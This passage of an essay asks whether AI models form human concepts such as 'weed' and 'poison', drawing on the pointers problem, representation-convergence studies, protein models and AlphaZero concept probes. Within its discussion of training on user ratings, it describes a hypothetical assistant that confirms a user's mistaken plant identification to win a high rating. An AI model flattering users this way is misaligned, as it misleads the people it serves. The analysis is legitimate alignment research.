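This comparison somewhat favors the split, since a verdict takes only one bit and a trait may take several. At five bits per number, the split would need 52,500 bits, slightly more than the table. But each additional gardener adds 1,000 entries to the table and only ten numbers to the split, so for 500 gardeners the table would need 500,000 bits and the split 75,000.

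Training rewards better prediction, not shorter storage, so the split is useful only if it helps the model predict verdicts it hasn't seen. When a new gardener has judged twenty plants, the table contains nothing about her opinion of the other 980. A model that has the plants' traits can estimate her preferences from those twenty verdicts and make a reasonable guess at the rest. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. People care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

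The benefit of separating traits from preferences depends on the number of different outlooks, not the number of gardeners. If the gardeners form two camps and everyone within a camp agrees, a model needs only two lists of 1,000 verdicts and a note of each gardener's camp. If all 50 agree, 1,000 labels are enough, and the split doesn't help a model predict the verdicts. With ten outlooks or fewer, storing a separate list for each takes fewer numbers than storing traits and preferences.

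| Outlooks among the 50 gardeners | Lists of verdicts | Traits and preferences | Preferences, if the model already has the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 10,500 | 500 |
| 2 | 2,050 | 10,070 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,010 | 10 |

The last column matters because a model may need the traits for other predictions anyway. Seed catalogs list the plants' heights, and people complain in diaries about roots that snap when pulled. A model that has learned the traits from such text needs only ten more numbers to reproduce the verdicts of gardeners who all agree. It could then work out which plants are weeds from neutral facts, even though learning the verdicts alone would not have favored this method.

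However, a preference that everyone shares doesn't vary between texts, so the model could build it into its weights without representing it in the activations. A researcher would then find a plant's traits and the verdict that it is a weed in the activations, but no separate representation of gardeners' preferences to read or steer. Separation is therefore more likely when writers' interests vary, and may be hardest for interests that almost everyone shares. "Weed" should be easier to split than "poison" as a description of arsenic, because people differ more about which plants they want than about whether they want to be poisoned.

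These counts only roughly predict what a trained network will do. The small transformers that tracked several artificial sources at once tended to divide their summaries into parts even when they lost some accuracy by doing so, so networks may split concepts somewhat more readily than the counts suggest.

Even after a successful split, the model's description of plants still depends on gardeners' interests. The verdicts contain no information about a trait that every gardener ignores, such as pollen shape. They also don't determine the ten traits uniquely. A model could replace height and spread with their sum and difference, adjust the preferences to match, and give the same verdicts. It would need other text, such as the catalogs, to identify height as a separate trait.

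### People are part of the world

One defense of concepts such as "weed" is that people are part of the world, so a complete world model has to include their interests, if only to predict where weeds will survive. This is true, and it is enough to defend the concept "promise", because a promise exists only among people who have expectations of one another.

This doesn't mean that a world model has to group plants by what people want. A complete model of a forest also has to include beavers, which cut down aspens more readily than pines. But an ecologist doesn't have to divide trees into those that beavers like and those they don't. She can treat the preference as a fact about beavers and combine it with facts about trees to predict which ones will fall. A model can treat a gardener's dislike of dandelions the same way.

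The defense works better where human purposes have shaped the things themselves. Carpenters build chairs to fit a sitting person, so knowing that an object is a chair helps predict its height and the strength of its legs, even for a learner with no interest in sitting. People have also shaped some weeds. Barnyard grass in rice fields has come to look like rice because for centuries farmers pulled up the plants that were easier to tell apart from the crop. "Weed" therefore helps predict more than what gardeners will do next, but it is less predictive than "chair" because most of a dandelion's traits are unrelated to people not wanting it in their lawns.

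"Poison" is a harder case. In *unnatural categories*, Yudkowsky imagines an objector who says the concept is perfectly natural because a simple experiment settles whether something is poisonous. The result doesn't depend on what the experimenter wants. But the experiment tests for effects on human bodies, and a chemist from another planet with no interest in people would have little reason to group arsenic with cyanide on that basis. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) makes the more general point that evidence can show how good a concept is, but only relative to a goal. For instance, people may have more use for a large color vocabulary in a world with bright synthetic dyes.

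A language model's goal is to predict text in which people often write "weed" and "poison", so it has to be able to apply these concepts as people do. But it could still work out whether something is a weed or a poison when it needs to, as the ecologist works out which trees will fall, without organizing its information about plants and chemicals around these concepts.

### What a wish refers to

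The gardeners' preferences concerned the same ten traits that the model used, but real people's wishes concern things as they conceive of them, and their conceptions can be wrong. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear, rather than the patterns of light that reach their eyes. They want these things to be as they hope, not just to look that way.

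Wentworth considers an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximize the expected value of u(X). Here u measures how much the agent values a state of affairs, and X stands for variables in its world model, most of which it never observes. The pointers problem is to find what in the real world, or in another agent's world model, corresponds to X.

Wentworth expects an answer for "tree", because even an alien could recognize the repeating pattern that trees form. There is probably no answer for "ghost". Someone who wants the ghosts in her attic to be happy doesn't just want to believe they are, but there is nothing in the attic for an AI to make happy. An AI that adopts her world model will predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variable her wish depends on.

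Wentworth also describes an AI that tries to learn people's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but most of the pictures don't show it. People give a low rank only to the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI concludes that they prefer genocides to go unreported. It has learned how people rate what they can see, but they care about what is actually happening in the world.

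A language model has an advantage here because it needs to represent ghosts as believers conceive of them to predict what believers write. The variables that people's wishes depend on are therefore likely to appear somewhere in its author models. But predicting text doesn't always require the model to match those variables to its own information about the world.

Suppose the diarist wants the dandelions gone, but half of the plants she calls dandelions are cat's-ear, a similar flower with branching stems. The model can predict her next entry using only the fact that she will be pleased when the yellow flowers disappear. But anyone trying to satisfy her wish would have to decide whether it was about dandelions or about any yellow flower on the lawn. More knowledge of botany wouldn't settle this, and the diary might not either. So even if a researcher could separate the diarist's interests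 from the model's information about plants, those interests would still refer to "dandelions" as she understands the word.

### Representing a wish and pursuing it

A system could know exactly what the diarist wanted without pursuing it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its world model. For example, a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips must have a representation of paperclips. So a system seems to need a representation of what people want in order to pursue it, but having one isn't enough. A con artist may understand precisely what his victim hopes for and use this to take her money.

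A base model can use the diarist's wishes to predict whether she will fetch a spade or a basket without itself preferring either. Further training as an assistant can connect the model's representation of a user's wishes to what it does for the user, but this connection may be weak, as it was in the small assistant that often criticized birdhouses whose makers wanted recognition.

If developers strengthen this connection by training the assistant on users' ratings, they face the difficulty Wentworth describes. A rating depends on what the user believes about an answer. If the diarist asks which of her plants are dandelions, she may give a high rating to an assistant that confirms her mistaken belief that the cat's-ear is one, and then pull it up along with the dandelions.

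## Would a learner without human text form the same concepts?

A language model's fluent use of the word "weed" doesn't show whether it got the concept from its training text or would have formed it anyway. One way to find out is to study learners that have never read human writing. If such a learner forms the same concept, text isn't necessary for it. If it doesn't, the language model may have got the concept from text, or the other learner may have been too small or trained on the wrong data.

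Researchers have studied networks trained on images, on protein sequences and on chess games that a program played against itself. None of this data is free of human influence, so it matters which influences remain in each.

### Comparing pictures with captions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and text, and the real things are the world that produces both.

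A vision model and a language model have no input in common, so Huh and colleagues compared them on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the language model does the same with its caption. For each pair i, the researchers found the k pictures closest to the picture (the set Vᵢ) and the k captions closest to the caption (the set Lᵢ), and counted how many pairs appeared in both sets. Averaged over n pairs, the score is

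alignment = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k.

A score of 1 means the two models find the same neighbors for every pair. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of vision models. But the highest score was 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared, on average, fewer than two neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. Vision models trained on captions as well as pictures scored higher than the others.

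They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Consider a learner trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under certain conditions, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If dandelions and lawns occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on text would both find this value if each event in the world corresponded to exactly one picture and exactly one text. Real text violates this condition. Diarists choose what to record, so dandelions and lawns may occur together more often in diaries than in gardens.

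The theory does better with colors. Huh and colleagues arranged colors by how often they occur together in images, and compared this with arrangements derived from language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive similarities between colors.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on neighbors because the set contains no closer ones. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more pictures. In the paper's illustration, the models search a large collection and choose different but reasonable matches for the same car. The vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about another car of the same make.

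As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but it means the models shared about one neighbor in 125. Two vision models or two language models compared with each other still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers instead set the number of neighbors at 1 percent of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently.

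More detailed captions only partly closed the gap. Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, and found that agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that larger models will not remove the gap, because it comes from differences in the information that pictures and text carry. If so, full convergence is ruled out, but partial agreement is still possible.

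Another problem is that some similarity measures depend on the size of the networks. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, most of the evidence for similarity in the overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about near neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger's team also used about 1 percent of a small collection as neighbors, so the remaining agreement may be the same agreement on broad categories.

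Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend returns when the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 language models, scores on a broad knowledge test correlated with alignment at 0.66 when the captions were careful human descriptions, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a model cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length. With good captions, the best alignment scores exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests used 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about large collections.

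A vision model and a language model may both group dandelions with other flowering plants. Agreement on such a broad category is little evidence that both models have the concept "weed", because calling a dandelion a weed draws a distinction within that group. A picture of the plant may also not show whether anyone wants it there.

### The people behind the camera

Human interests could explain even perfect agreement between vision models and language models. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and which pictures to put online. Gardeners photograph roses far more often than moss, so a vision model may learn as little about moss as a model trained on gardening books. Ordinary cameras record three color channels because human eyes have three types of color receptor, which makes the match with human color perception less surprising. For some vision models, people also chose the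 categories and labeled the pictures.

Koepke and colleagues write that agreement on broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues say that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so AI models might converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The same problem affects the supporting evidence from *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025). The paper found that when people prefer one picture for a caption over another, the vision model's representation of the preferred picture is closer to the language model's representation of the caption. The models therefore share some fine distinctions with people, but they could have acquired them from the pictures people chose to take and the text people chose to write.

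Similarity scores also don't determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem, a term from the philosophy of mind. If nearly all photographs of dandelions show them on lawns, part of a vision model might represent either dandelions or yellow flowers on grass, and its similarity scores on ordinary photographs would be almost the same in both cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data share structure but rejects the claim that they converge on reality. It argues that events in the world are not representations, so representations cannot converge to them.

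### Monkeys, children and 200 networks

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 pretrained networks with macaques, which can't read, and with American adults and children and members of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. In each of three tasks, the participant saw a sample picture and chose which of several others matched it. The tasks became more abstract, from similarity in appearance and meaning, to the regularity of shapes, to relations between things.

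As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the monkeys', differed more from those of human adults. But the networks' internal representations still shared structure with all the human groups. How closely a network resembled people depended on its architecture, its size, how it was trained and whether its training included language.

This makes it plausible that language contributes to human-like abstraction in networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language, because pretrained networks usually differ in several of these ways at once. The matching tasks are also limited to appearance, shape and relations, so they don't test concepts such as "weed".

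Animals would be an imperfect comparison for those concepts anyway. Macaques never read about poison, but they have bodies much like ours and must avoid many of the same plants. If they grouped poisonous plants together, they could be doing so because of needs they share with people, and a learner with no body might not form the same group.

### Sequences that nobody wrote

Proteins provide a cleaner case, because no one composed most of their sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what it does. Researchers train protein language models by hiding some of the amino acids in a sequence and having the model predict them. (Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way, but the results here are for proteins.)

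Protein language models trained only on amino acid sequences learn about the protein's folded shape. According to *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models*, better predictions of hidden amino acids go together with more accurate predictions of structure.

The models' attention heads provide further evidence. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of machine learning for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63 percent of the strongest attention connections are between amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. Up to 51 percent of attention goes to binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, compared with a background rate of 4.8 percent. One head directed 64 percent of its attention to places where cells chemically modify a protein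 after building it, compared with a background rate of 0.8 percent.

The review warns that these are correlations, and that a model may not rely on the structure to make its predictions. Researchers also found these concepts by comparing the models with lists biologists had already compiled. This method can show that a model shares a concept with biologists, but not how many concepts it has that they lack. Those lists are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database contained only about 350 short functional patterns as of 2025, because identifying them by experiment is slow.

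"Close together in the folded protein" is a physical concept, but "binding site" depends partly on what organisms need. If a mutation damages a site that an organism needs to survive, that version of the protein tends to disappear. The surviving sequences therefore vary less at the site, and a model can use this pattern to predict them. So a learner can form a concept that reflects an organism's needs without reading about them, if those needs have shaped its data.

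Most proteins did not evolve in response to human allergies. A model of protein sequences may represent the shape of a peanut protein in detail, but it is unlikely to group that protein with others just because they make some people ill.

### Chess without human games

Unlike the chess networks trained on Lichess games, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned without any record of human play. It started with random weights and the rules of the game, then improved by playing against itself until it was stronger than any human. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result, which a search procedure uses to explore possible continuations.

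In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network. They tested 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops, and many more from Stockfish 8, whose designers had written human chess knowledge into its evaluation of positions. They fitted linear probes at every layer and at many points in training. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

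The probes could decode many human concepts from the network. They predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 (1 is a perfect fit). They could barely predict this score early in training, so the network had learned something relevant to it from playing. The probes also accurately detected whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate.

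Other concepts were hard to decode, particularly those about pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same color as a bishop. As training continued past 100,000 steps, the probes also became less accurate at reading Stockfish's measure of the balance of pieces from the later layers. AlphaZero may have learned to assign pieces different values from those Stockfish's designers chose.

Some differences from Stockfish reflect how engineers built the two programs. Among the probe's largest errors on the overall score, McGrath and colleagues found 12 cases where it rated White's position too highly, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to its search, so its score doesn't need to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead slightly. A "human concept" taken from a chess program can therefore include details that no human player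 has in mind.

The probes used positions from human games, which AlphaZero had not trained on. The results therefore show how it represents the kinds of position people reach. They don't show that the network uses the decoded concepts to choose its moves.

### Concepts that surprised grandmasters

To find concepts that human players lack, researchers can't begin with a list of human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior ones that its search had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that had a higher reading throughout the preferred continuation:

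minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the preferred and inferior continuations. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favors a direction that involves few activations. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.

The researchers then tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have it. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that this filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games.

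Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

All four grandmasters improved, but each answered only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth's gain amounts to one more correct answer. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced without seeing the solutions. It is therefore weak evidence about how much they learned.

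The grandmasters' comments are more informative about novelty. They described some ideas as "something new" and "not natural". In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. In a line from another puzzle, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. Grandmasters already know about retreats and queen sacrifices, so the novelty seems to have been mainly in when AlphaZero used them and how it combined them. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, and that AlphaZero doesn't have these habits.

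### Physical concepts and concepts that serve a goal

A threat of checkmate matters only to someone who wants to win or to predict what such a player will do. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the human goal of winning by rewarding it for wins. If they had rewarded it for losing as quickly as possible, it would probably have represented chess positions differently. So a learner can form concepts that serve a human goal without reading human text, if people give it the goal in another way.

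The concepts found in learners without human text therefore have several sources.

| Concept | Where researchers found it | What favored it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between colors | Statistics of images | How light and surfaces behave, and what people photograph |
| Closeness in a folded protein | Protein models | Physical constraints on the sequence |
| Binding site | Protein models | What organisms need to survive |
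| Threat of checkmate | AlphaZero | A goal its programmers supplied |

These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis more clearly for physical and structural concepts than for concepts that depend on human purposes, because none of these studies tested whether a learner without text had a concept such as "weed", "poison" or "cruel". The AlphaZero results suggest that a lawn-mowing robot rewarded for an even lawn might form something close to a gardener's concept of a weed. A robot rewarded for feeding bees in the same garden probably wouldn't.

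### Separating text from the world

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train three learners of the same design on recordings that nobody had framed, for example from cameras and other sensors placed at random in many gardens. They would provide no labels and no rewards based on human preferences. The first learner's recordings would contain no people or tended gardens, the second's would include gardeners at work, and the third would get the second's recordings plus human text.

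The researchers would then fit probes for "dandelion", "chair", "weed" and "cruel", using only a few labeled examples of each, and test them on new cases. Untrained networks would provide a baseline. The second learner would get an equal amount of additional recordings, so that any advantage the third had would not come merely from having more data. For "weed", the possible explanations predict different results.

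| Learner's data | If the plants alone are enough | If people's behavior is enough | If text is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings without people | Concept found | Not found | Not found |
| Recordings with people | Concept found | Concept found | Not found |
| Recordings with people, and text | Concept found | Concept found | Concept found |

The second learner is needed because gardeners' behavior is evidence about which plants they want. If this learner formed the concept of a weed, text would be only one way for human interests to enter a world model.

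None of the studies above made this comparison. The vision models come closest to the second learner, but people chose their images, and the models differ from language models in ways other than whether they learned from text. The study with monkeys and children included networks with and without language training, but those networks also varied in size, architecture and other aspects of training.

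If the probes found no concept of a weed in the first two learners, that wouldn't prove the learners lacked one. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. McGrath and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason they couldn't decode many of the pawn concepts from AlphaZero. Each of their probes could use only a few activations, and information about pawns may be spread over many squares.
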